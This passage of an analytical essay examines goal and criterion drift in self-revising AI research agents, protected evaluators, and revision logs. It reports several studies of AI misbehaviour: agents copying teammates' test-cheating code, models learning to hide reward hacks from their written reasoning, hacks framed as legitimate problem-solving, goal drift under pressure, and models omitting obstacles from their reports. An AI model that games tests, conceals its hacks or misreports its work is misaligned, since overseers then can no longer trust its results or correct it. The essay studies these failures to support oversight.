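Drift is harder to identify when an agent drops a difficult question because work on it has produced no measurable gain. Suppose ten more experiments have a 5% chance of answering the question, while ten experiments on easier questions would produce results worth 10 units. If the answer is worth 100 units, continuing has an expected value of 5, and the agent is right to stop. If the answer is worth 1,000, continuing has an expected value of 50, and stopping is drift. The measured gain so far is zero in both cases, so a criterion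 based on it can't distinguish them.

*Argus* (2026) describes a real example from a system for long research projects. One project was looking for a way to reduce hallucination in models that handle both images and text. After seven decisions to turn back within 12 hours, it gave up on finding a new method and instead audited five existing ones on three benchmarks. *Argus* acknowledges that such a change looks the same from outside as a failure that the system has rationalised, and that the finished product doesn't show which it was. For a change of objective, it requires both evidence that the old one was unreachable or badly specified and approval from a separate role. The seven setbacks are fair evidence against the methods the system tried but weak evidence that no method would work, and the switch was drift if a few more days of searching would have found one.

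A surprising result can also justify a direction that the user would not have funded beforehand. People often reject an idea that they would gladly support after seeing the result, and following the result then serves their purpose. But if the user would still refuse after seeing the evidence, because the new direction serves some other purpose, following it is drift, even if the science is good.

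A revision also counts as drift if the result behind it isn't real. SwarmResearch worked on a method of speeding up text generation in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. One run with a new acceptance rule was faster, and the model doing the research reasoned that the rule had raised the acceptance rate. Virk and colleagues measured the rate, ran more random seeds and found no support for the claim. If an agent had reorganised its search around the first run, it would have drifted, even though it acted in good faith.

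### How a mistaken criterion can hide its mistakes

Drift would matter less if agents reliably noticed and reversed it. The self-concealment argument gives a reason to doubt that they will:

1. The agent revises its criterion in light of evidence.
2. The criterion determines which evidence the agent gathers next.
3. A mistaken criterion can therefore keep out the evidence against it.
4. Drift can therefore persist without an outside check.

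An objection to the opening premise is that some of the evidence comes from a source the agent can't change. Ahmed and colleagues let Organon rewrite nearly all of its search procedures, but not the official evaluator. The agent can withdraw a revision if later scores are poor, so a fixed evaluator catches some drift. But the scores don't reflect experiments the agent never runs, so a long run without improvement could mean the criterion is bad or the problem has no better solution.

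The criterion also needn't determine everything the agent tries, because the agent can reserve part of its budget for random experiments. If a fraction p of the possible experiments would expose the mistake, the chance that m random experiments include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With 200 experiments and a 10% reserve, m is 20. The chance is 64% if p is 5%, but only 18% if p is 1%. Both figures are optimistic, because the agent can draw only from ideas it can generate, and a first attempt at a new approach often scores below a polished version of the old one.

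SwarmResearch offers some support for reserved exploration, although its exploration isn't random. After much work on other ways to speed up text generation, the 23rd search agent to finish went back to the original program and tried processing several sequences at once. This became the most valuable part of a solution that ran 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation. A single long-running agent reached 1.80 times in about 12 hours. SwarmResearch's solution was somewhat less accurate, at 60.6% against 65.8%.

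The inference to hidden mistakes applies mainly when a criterion underrates an approach, because the agent never tries that approach and so learns nothing about it. If the criterion overrates an approach, the agent tries it, gets poor results and has a reason to reconsider.

One objection to this conclusion is that several agents with different criteria could each cover what the others neglect. How well this works depends on how much the agents actually differ. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training data may make correlated errors. Virk and colleagues describe teams in which agents see a teammate's stronger solution in shared memory and abandon their own directions to improve it.

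This is an argument for an outside check, such as a fixed evaluator, a random reserve or a second agent, all of which work from outside the criterion. It shows only that drift can persist without such a check, not how often it does.

### How small revisions add up

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is hard to detect in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A criterion can drift in the same way. Suppose that after each revision, a reviewer scores a fixed set of proposals with the old and new criteria, and approves the change if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9 or higher, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

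Put every criterion's scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose each revision has the form

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.312 × error.

The error also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of all earlier criteria. The factor 0.312 keeps the variance of the new scores at 1, because 0.95² + 0.312² is about 1. Each criterion then has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and the reviewer approves it. But each revision also multiplies the correlation with the original criterion by 0.95, so after k revisions that correlation is 0.95^k.

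The last column below gives the share of proposal pairs that the new and original criteria rank in the same order. Chance would give 50%. Calculating this share also requires assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Revisions | Correlation with the original | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 62% |

Total drift depends most on whether the errors in successive revisions are independent. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, so a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees. If five revisions of this size all turn the criterion in the same direction, it ends up about 91 degrees from the original, and the correlation falls to roughly zero. If later revisions undo earlier ones, the criterion stays close to the original.

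Some evidence suggests that agents' departures from instructions lean in particular directions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row with an instruction that favoured one value over another, and planted comments in the code that argued for the other value. When the instruction favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini was violating it in every run by the ninth task. Pressure in the opposite direction had little effect. If a model's learned preferences bias its criterion revisions in the same way, 0.95^k understates the change.

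Other failures are sudden, and a reviewer who watches for a gradual decline could miss them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these runs rarely recovered.

A more basic objection is that distance from a flawed original isn't itself an error. Suppose an ideal criterion ranks proposals exactly by their value to the purpose, and the original has a correlation of 0.60 with it. After ten revisions, the agent's criterion has a correlation of 0.60 with the original. The revised criterion's correlation with the ideal could then be anything from −0.28 to 1. If the revisions were pure noise, the expected correlation is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, and the agent has drifted. If the agent learned from its results, its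 criterion may now match the ideal.

Bai and colleagues found a harmless departure from an initial plan. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of its sampled work still served the task. Most of the unplanned work was within scope that was approved after the agent wrote the plan. A large departure from the original criterion is a good reason to examine the revised one, but a strict limit on the size of departures would block good revisions along with bad ones.

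### Measurements of goal drift

Goal drift is easier to measure than criterion drift, because researchers can set the goal themselves and score actions against it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed the models towards a competing goal, such as profit, without any instruction to switch. The main drift score is the share of the budget that a model put into suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

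When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. An emphatic instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift sharply. Models had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no misaligned purchases in 240 runs. Models were also more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones, which suggests that checking only new actions would miss some of the drift.

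To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most drift scores fell, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that models copy patterns in their own history, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

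*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study's pressure test with newer models, and all of them stayed essentially on goal for 30 steps. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift, and some identified the right goal but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. Inherited drift is a concern for research agents, which often start from a record that an earlier session or a weaker model wrote.

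*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change themselves, a case closer to criterion revision. It reports that safety behaviour could weaken as an agent accumulated memories, and agents could introduce security flaws when they made and reused tools.

Asking agents about their goals only partly protects against drift. Arike and colleagues found that models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. But *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises evaluations that trust an agent's own report that it has finished. Criterion drift is harder to detect through self-reports, because an agent whose criteria have drifted can still state its goal correctly.

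### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that are supposed to check one another may copy one another instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

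When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' code, in which submissions that passed the visible tests were marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No agent rewrote a stated criterion, so this is reward hacking, not criterion drift. But research agents also use shared records to decide what to try, and in this experiment a shared record changed the agents' behaviour while their instructions and the underlying model stayed the same.

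Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated, perhaps partly because the record still showed them code that passed the test. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

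Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so restarting with a clean context removed most of the difference.

Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. It is still unclear whether agents would copy a teammate's poor judgment about which experiments to run as readily as they copied code that passed a test.

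## What the agent is not allowed to change

Developers can limit drift by preventing a research agent from changing some of its own parts. These parts are its protected core, which usually includes the task evaluator and the budget. Lenat gave EURISKO a small protected core after one of the system's rules inflated its own rating. Current systems vary widely in how much they protect. Organon, which Ahmed and colleagues built at Huawei, protects unusually little.

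### What Organon can edit

The starting program x₀, the evaluator f and the budget B stay the same throughout an Organon run. The history H also carries over from one revision to the next. The agent can change nearly everything else, including its rules for selecting a past program to build on, varying it and deciding which programs survive in the working pool. It can also change its diagnostic tools, its memory, the instructions for the worker agents that write new programs, and its procedure for making further revisions.

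H has weaker protection than f. Every program stays on record with its score and ancestry, but editable rules decide which programs remain in the pool and what the workers read about the past. A useful program can therefore drop out of the search while staying on record. In one task, the agent had to rearrange the columns of data tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The starting program still had the best result on one of the five datasets, but it had left the pool long before the agent noticed. The agent then added a step to each round that revisits old programs like this one.

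The evaluator decides which program the run returns, but during the run the agent can rank programs by its own criteria. In a task to speed up GPU code, the agent found that the measured speed of an unchanged program varied by about 5% either way, so it began ranking programs by the average of several measurements.

### One cycle of revision

Organon can change its rules only between bounded stretches of search. Each cycle has four steps:

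1. The agent chooses a horizon k, the number of attempts it will make before reconsidering. It can be anything from 1 to the whole remaining budget.
2. The agent makes up to k attempts while its rules stay still. Each attempt uses one unit of B, even if the program doesn't run.
3. The agent inspects the results, including the scores, the errors, the workers' findings and how much of the effort went into a single family of programs.
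4. The agent continues with the same rules, revises them, withdraws an earlier change or ends the run.

A contest problem about stacks of boxes shows how one revision can lead to the next. After about fifty attempts, the agent compared each redesign's outcome with the length of its starting program. All the large gains had come from programs of about 27 kilobytes or less, while ten redesigns of longer programs had gained nothing. The agent therefore changed its selection rule to start redesigns from short programs. It then found that the survival rule, which kept only the highest scorers, had removed every short program from the pool, so it reserved a place for the strongest short program. The new selection rule still failed when the pool held only one short program, so the agent had to fix that too.

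The agent clearly revised its criterion based on evidence. But the best program of the run came from ordinary refinement of the leading design, so it's hard to tell whether the effort on short programs helped.

To make withdrawal possible, the software stores a way to undo each change. If a change turns the active set of components Γ into Γ′, the software also keeps an operation u such that

u(Γ′) ≃ Γ.

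The symbol ≃ means that the same components are active again, provided nothing else has changed. On the box problem, the agent ran eight workers at once, found that they finished 0.205 programs per minute compared with 0.269 for five, and went back to five.

The median run had 13 stretches of search. The first stretch had a median of four attempts. On 19 of the 21 tasks, the later stretches were longer on average than the early ones.

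### Results on 21 tasks

Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on contest programming, GPU code, mathematical constructions and computer systems, with a maximum of 100 attempts per task. The agent made between 2 and 22 revisions per run, with a median of 11. It made the first after a median of four attempts. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total gain followed the first revision. The agent withdrew at least one change on 12 tasks.

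Organon's best results were on ten contest problems, where the search used public test cases and the final comparison used private ones. It came first on all ten. Its mean score on the private cases was 2,478.6, 20.5% above the 2,056.3 of EvoX, the strongest competitor. Elsewhere, Organon won three of four GPU tasks but only one of three mathematical ones. It tied on one of the four systems tasks and won the other three by about 1% or less.

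The 70% figure is weaker evidence for self-revision than it sounds. An agent that first revises its rules after four attempts still has 96 left, and almost any search that keeps improving would make most of its gain in those 96. On seven tasks nothing improved until the first revision. That is slightly stronger evidence, but the agent had made at most eight attempts by then.

The comparison with EvoX is better evidence because both systems used the same language model and the same maximum number of candidates. They still differ in many ways; for example, on some tasks Organon compiled programs and sent faulty ones back for repair before the official test. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task only once and acknowledge that the order of events doesn't establish what caused the gains. They call for repeated runs and for ablations (experiments that remove one feature at a time). The most useful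 ablation would switch off Organon's revisions.

### What other systems keep fixed

The agent in *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) can change much less. Its search strategy has three editable parts: which past results to build on, what kind of variation to request, and which other results to show the language model as inspiration. A fixed rule determines when the strategy is revised. If the best score rises by less than a set threshold over a window of W attempts, a language model writes a new strategy, and the system checks that it works before using it. If repeated attempts to write a valid strategy fail, the old one stays in place.

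A fixed formula also scores each strategy:

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.

Here s_start and s_end are the best scores at the start and end of the window. Raising the best score from 10 to 12 over 25 attempts gives a J of 0.96, while raising it from 100 to 102 gives 1.85, because the formula gives more weight to gains at higher scores, which are assumed to be harder to achieve. A strategy that brings no improvement within its window gets a J of zero, even if it produced the program that a later breakthrough built on. The agent in EvoX can't correct this bias towards quick gains, whereas Organon could rewrite such a formula, though it might make it worse.

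In *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent cannot change the language models or the evaluator. It can rewrite only the code that decides which lines of work to extend, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system tests each new version of this code by replaying records of past searches and looking up the stored result of each attempt, so it needs no new experiments. The existing version is always among the candidates, so the system never adopts one with a lower average replay score.

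That guarantee applies only to the past. The replay score compares the best result a policy reaches with the best result in the record, so a policy gets no credit for anything beyond the record. The score therefore favours policies that reach known results in fewer attempts. A policy that would have found something better in an unexplored direction scores no higher in replay, because no earlier policy explored that direction.

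Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with an otherwise identical system whose policy never changes, a control that Organon lacks. On two GPU tasks, Dream-RSI reached similar performance with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On two others, it achieved 2.09 and 1.44 times the performance with a similar budget. The fixed policy did slightly better on one of three mathematical tasks. Zheng and colleagues skipped the control for their largest experiment because a second full search would have cost more than $100,000, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

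*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of past versions, picks one as a parent, has it write a modified version of itself and tests the result on programming problems. The agent can't change the underlying language model, the archive's rules or the way the system picks parents. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent wrote all the modifications instead, the gains tapered off early.

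*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fixed part of that system, a handwritten prompt that turns past results into an instruction for the next change. Hyperagents makes this step editable, so the agent can improve how it improves itself. In a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its median accuracy over five runs was 71%, compared with 0% for a version that couldn't change its improvement procedure. The gap exaggerates the benefit, since the initial agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from Hyperagents' result.

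| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Organon | Search rules, tools, memory, worker instructions, revision procedure | Evaluator, number of attempts, starting program, past records |
| EvoX | Choice of past results, type of variation, examples shown to the model | Evaluator, number of attempts, rule for when to revise, formula for scoring strategies |
| Dream-RSI | Code for choosing lines of work, running them in parallel and stopping | Evaluator, language models, replay score |
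| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and workflow | Benchmark, language model, archive rules, choice of parent, prompt for the next change |
| Hyperagents | Tools, workflow, procedure for making further changes | Evaluator, task data, language model, number of rounds, choice of parent |

EvoX and Hyperagents keep almost opposite parts of the system fixed. EvoX can change how it chooses past results to build on, but not the procedure that makes those changes. Hyperagents can rewrite its revision procedure, but in the main experiments a fixed formula chose which agents to build on, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The label "self-improving" is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can revise its exploration criterion.

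### Limits and what they cost

A fixed evaluator prevents an agent from raising its score by rewriting the test. Xin and colleagues' EurekAgent keeps its evaluator outside the agent's workspace and also blocks the agent from editing the official results files. But the agent can't repair a fault in the test either. KernelBench, which Organon used for its GPU tasks, recognises one common type of program only if a particular line starts at the left margin. On one task, the first three programs all scored zero for this reason, although in the agent's own checks they all worked and one ran 1.5 times as fast as the standard version. The agent could only tell its workers to write the line differently.

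The budget limits how much a bad criterion can waste, but only for the resource it counts. Organon counts candidates, so repairing a program before its official test uses no extra attempts. On one contest problem, the agent built its own scorer, which reproduced the official scores exactly in about eight seconds. An agent with such a scorer could try many more than B programs. EurekAgent's limits on running time and spending cover more of the resources an agent might use, but they can end a run just before a discovery.

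A fixed budget also affects what an agent tries. On a problem about planning a cleaning route, Organon stopped attempting deep redesigns once 14 or fewer attempts remained, because a risky design usually needs several more attempts before it produces a gain. That is sensible within one run, but an organisation that splits its budget into many short runs may never get deep redesigns.

If the agent can revise its rules only between bounded stretches, each set of rules gets a trial. The length of the trial is a compromise between giving good rules time to show an improvement and dropping harmful ones quickly. Suppose a good new rule improves on the parent program in 20% of attempts. In a trial of 5 attempts, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of producing no improvement, so the agent would often discard it. In a trial of 15 attempts, that chance falls to 3.5%, but a harmful rule would also run for 15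 attempts before the agent could drop it.

Being able to undo rule changes makes it safer to experiment with them, although it can't recover the attempts already used. Results obtained under a withdrawn rule also stay in the history, where later work may build on them, which is often useful. For example, on a task to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud providers, Organon restored an earlier version of one component and kept the programs and diagnostics it had gathered under the later version. But if the withdrawn rule had favoured a poor line of work, the pool could stay full of programs from that line. An agent also has to notice a problem before it will withdraw the change that caused it.

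Human approval can catch mistakes that the agent misses, but it takes time. At ten minutes per review, the median Organon run, with 11 revisions, takes 110 minutes to review, and the run with 22 takes 220. The 21 runs together made 232 revisions, which would take nearly 39 hours to review. Waiting for the reviewer may take even longer. If the reviewer takes three hours to respond to each request, the median run is paused for 33 hours.

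Ten minutes may also be too little for a revision that replaces the main search loop. The *Hyperagents* paper warns that self-modifying systems could eventually change much faster than people can audit them. One compromise is to require approval only for changes to the exploration criterion and let the agent adjust settings such as the number of workers by itself. However, 19 of the 21 Organon runs changed how they selected parents, so most of them would still have needed approval. Another compromise is to let users decide how closely to supervise, as SAGA does by offering three modes with different amounts of human involvement. EurekAgent lets the agent pause for clarification if the task setup is ambiguous or broken, but does so before the search begins, when a pause is less disruptive.

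A cap on the size of each change helps prevent sudden failures. A softer version penalises certain changes instead of forbidding them. Ahmed and colleagues describe RRSI, a system that discourages edits tailored to one benchmark, unstable gains and unjustified growth in resource use. RRSI's own improvement procedure stays fixed, according to *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026). Penalising changes resembles regularisation in machine learning, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) includes regularisation among the methods that self-improving agents have borrowed from machine learning.

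Small changes can still add up, as the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.95 per revision showed. The cap also slows down large changes that are needed. If the right criterion has a correlation of only 0.36 with the current one, reaching it in steps of 0.95 takes four revisions even if every step goes in exactly the right direction. Organon's median run revised its rules at most about once every eight attempts. At that rate, about 24 attempts, or a quarter of the budget, would pass between the first revision and the fourth.

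A cap on distance from an anchor, such as the original criterion, stops small changes from adding up without limit. Its cost depends on how good the anchor is. Let r be the correlation between the original criterion and an ideal one, and let a be the correlation between the revised criterion and the original. The revised criterion's correlation with the ideal then lies between

ra − √((1 − r²)(1 − a²)) and ra + √((1 − r²)(1 − a²)).

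If r is 0.60, as in the earlier example, and the cap requires a to be at least 0.80, the revised criterion's correlation with the ideal can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Raising that minimum to 0.95 narrows the range to 0.32 to 0.82. The looser cap leaves room for a lot of improvement, so an anchor needn't be as restrictive as it sounds. None of the five systems in the table limits how far its search rules can move from the original ones, so they provide no evidence on how well this works in practice.

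### Why a protected core is not enough

Protecting the evaluator stops the agent from rewriting the score, but even without tampering, the score can be a poor measure of what people want. *Dream-RSI* gives an example from a search for faster software for the lasso, a standard method for picking out the few variables that matter in a large dataset. With one of the two language models tested, the revised search policy found a program that was on average 18% faster across six new datasets than the fixed policy's program. It used 317 attempts instead of 550. But the whole improvement came from one very large dataset. The program was slower on the other five, including all four biological datasets, where it took 13% to 20% longer, so the average would have led a biologist to choose the wrong program.

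Repeated self-modification can worsen a flaw like this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the improvement loop could amplify the resulting misalignment from one generation to the next. Hyperagents hides the final test from the agent, which helps, but its developers acknowledge that the agent can still game its training tasks.

A protected core also leaves the agent free to choose which questions to ask. One of Organon's tasks was to distribute AI models across GPUs. After four independently designed programs reached the same result on every test case, further checks convinced the agent that the score couldn't go higher. It then looked for simpler programs with the same score, although the official evaluator did not measure simplicity. The run ended after 16 of its 100 attempts. The agent was probably right about the limit, since all three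 competing systems finished with the same score. But an agent could also wrongly decide that a question was settled and abandon it without changing the evaluator or budget.

A fixed evaluator catches only some bad criteria, because a system can score well despite a faulty one. Several of Organon's revisions followed a run of poor results. But on the task about rearranging table columns, Organon used a rule with a sign error to compare the remaining opportunities for gains in accuracy and speed. The error led Organon to favour repair and exploration over combining programs to gain speed. Organon never detected the error and still got the best score of the four systems. It is unknown what the run would have found without the error.

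Developers could instead put the exploration criterion itself in the protected core. The system in *Hyperagents* improved substantially with a fixed rule for choosing parents, which suggests that developers can protect part of the criterion without preventing substantial improvement. Protecting all of it would give up the benefits of revision and preserve every flaw in the original. Researchers are also moving toward protecting less. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats systems whose outer rules stay largely fixed as precursors to full self-improvement, and *Hyperagents* proposes making the evaluation procedure, and eventually the hardware, open to modification.

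Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a more active core, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. This core could assess how the agent searches as well as its scores. To assess the search, it would need its own standard for what counts as a bad change of direction, which people would have to write before the agent had made the discoveries that might justify the change.

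## Recording changes of criterion

People can judge an agent's change of direction only if they can find out what changed. A revision log records each change the agent makes to its exploration criterion, along with the reason, the evidence and the effect. Readers should be able to use the log to reconstruct the criterion in use at any point in the run, see why the agent changed it, and undo the change. EURISKO's records from the early 1980s met part of this standard.

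### EURISKO's record-keeping slots

Lenat used the prefix "My" for slots that described an entry in the program rather than the thing it stood for. In the entry for the energy gun, MyCreator named Lenat, who had typed the entry in, whereas a Creator slot would have named the gun's inventor. MyTimeOfCreation recorded 4 June 1981 at 16:19:46, and MyModeOfCreation showed that he had made the entry by editing the one for nuclear missiles. If a rule created an entry, MyCreator held the rule's name, and MyTimeOfCreation also pointed to the task the program was working on. MyInitialWorth held the entry's original rating and MyWorth its current one.

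EURISKO's function for storing values, PUT, took an extra argument for the value's justification. This could show, for example, that the program had calculated the value from inputs gathered under a severe time limit, which made the value less reliable. For each of more than a hundred tasks, EURISKO also recorded when and why it had worked on the task, how long it took and what resulted. Other rules could search all this information for patterns, such as a fault shared by everything one new rule had created.

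These slots recorded only a rule's original and current ratings. A rule that had risen from 500 to 900 and then fallen to 400 looked the same as one that had gone straight from 500 to 400, so nobody could reconstruct the ranking in between. EURISKO's rules could also edit the records, and H59's false claims to discoveries were in effect false log entries. A modern agent should therefore have no way to alter past entries. The software that runs the agent can write the log instead, and only add to it.

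### A sample entry

The invented entry below records the swap of weights from the earlier example, in which Proposal A refined the current best design and Proposal B was an untried approach.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revision | Number 7, after experiment 50 of 100 |
| Old rule | c = 0.6 × gain + 0.3 × novelty + 0.1 × cheapness |
| New rule | c = 0.3 × gain + 0.6 × novelty + 0.1 × cheapness |
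| Evidence cited | Experiments 21 to 50 all refined the current best design, and none improved on it |
| Predicted effect | At least 2 of experiments 51 to 70 will beat the best score so far; under the old rule, at most 1 would |
| Changes in rank | B rises from second to first (0.56 to 0.71); A falls from first to second (0.62 to 0.38) |
| Approved by | The reviewer on duty, before experiment 51 |
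| Condition for reversal | If the prediction fails, restore the old weights and the pool saved after experiment 50 |

The agent has to supply the evidence and the prediction, but the control software can fill in the rules and calculate the ranks. The ranks are probably the most useful field for a reviewer, because it is much easier to judge whether B should run before A than whether 0.6 is a sensible weight for novelty.

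A criterion written as a formula is easy to store. If the criterion is a language model's judgment, the log should include the exact instructions, the model version and the ratings, because the same model may rate the same proposals differently the next time. The log should also include a copy of the agent's history from when the ratings were made, because novelty ratings depend on it.

### Why the prediction comes first

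Suppose each experiment has a 15% chance of beating the old best score if the swap was a good idea, and a 3% chance if it wasn't. The prediction in the sample entry then comes true 82% of the time after a good swap and 12% of the time after a bad one. A reader who initially thought the swap was equally likely to be good or bad should be 87% confident that it was good if the prediction succeeds, and 17% confident if it fails.

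If the agent waits for the results before giving its reasons for swapping criteria, it can search for any measure that improved. With ten unrelated measures, each with a 12% chance of improving by luck, at least one will improve 72% of the time. The agent could therefore find an explanation whether or not the swap was good, so the explanation is not evidence for the swap.

An explanation given after the fact can still be correct. On a contest problem about fencing off territory, Organon's agent set no new record in its last 23 attempts, and attributed this to its own earlier instruction to make structural changes to the leading program. Results reported by Ahmed and colleagues make that plausible. Edits of more than 140 lines had improved the parent program in only 1 of 11 attempts, compared with 24 of 61 for edits of 20 to 140 lines. But the search may also have been near the best score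 it could reach. If the agent had recorded a prediction with the original instruction, it would have been easier to tell these explanations apart.

The sample entry also gives the old rule's expected result, because a prediction is worth little if it would come true under the old rule as well. The log should include revisions that the agent considered and dropped. If the agent drafted twenty revisions and recorded only the one that worked, the success would look much more impressive than it was.

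### When the code doesn't match the description

An entry can be complete and written without intent to deceive, yet still misdescribe what the agent is doing. On AHC025, a contest problem about dividing items into groups of nearly equal weight, Organon's survival rule was meant to keep the best programs in the working pool, but it ranked them in reverse order, so each cull kept the five weakest programs and dropped the strongest. The mistake may have arisen because lower scores are better on this problem.

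The best score couldn't reveal the error, because the best program stays on record whatever the survival rule does. The agent found the error in the survival records, which showed that strong programs had dropped out of the pool while a weak one remained. It corrected the order and brought back a discarded program, from which the final winner descended. A log of the rules alone would not have been enough to repair the damage, because the agent also needed the discarded program.

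Other runs had similar mismatches. On a problem about redrawing a map, the agent intended a mix of kinds of change, but when it counted its workers' instructions, it found that 28 of 32 were to repair the parent program and only one was to explore. On the territory problem, the agent had a rule that favoured parts of the search with untried topics, but its software couldn't read the format of the workers' topic labels, so for a while the rule ran on no data.

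Ahmed and colleagues divide a revision into five stages: the diagnosis, the written component, its activation, its use in later search, and the observed consequences. They count a revision only if the agent activated it and later search used it. Even then, the rule in use can differ from what the component's name suggests. In several runs, the search loop wrote the workers' instructions and bypassed the component registered for that job, so the researchers had to find the actual rule in the loop's code.

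A small test would catch many of these errors with little effort. Before a survival rule takes effect, the agent lists which of ten sample programs the rule should keep, and the control software runs the rule on all ten. A reversed rule would fail immediately. A rule that works on the sample but never runs in the real search would still pass, so the log also needs counts of what the rule did after it took effect.

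### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A revision can be good even when the stated reason for it is wrong. EURISKO's energy-gun fleets lost mainly because of armour, but the program inferred that a weapon unable to hit at one range probably isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this a good rule, but someone who later relied on the stated reason would have misunderstood why the fleets lost.

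Training can also make the reasons that language models write misleading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

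Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and hacking rose by 26%, as those features did. Silent hacks would then have gone from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when in this example it had grown. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence.

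A revision log could come under the same pressure. If developers train an agent on whether reviewers approve its revisions, they reward reasons that sound acceptable as well as good revisions. Developers can avoid this by keeping the log's reasons out of the training reward, much as Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

That precaution isn't sufficient. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models whose training included a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. With the penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem, even though nobody had set out to penalise talk of cheating. An agent can also disclose an action but misrepresent what kind of action it is. The Machine Intelligence Research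 Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with a written rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the evidence behind it. In the sample entry, the agent attributes the swap to thirty failed refinements. A reviewer could restore the agent's state just before the swap, replace some of those failures with successes, and have the agent decide again several times. If it still swaps the weights as often as before, the failed refinements probably weren't the reason. This test takes some computing time but no new experiments.

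### Failures that never reach the log

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so better conduct doesn't guarantee fuller reports. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

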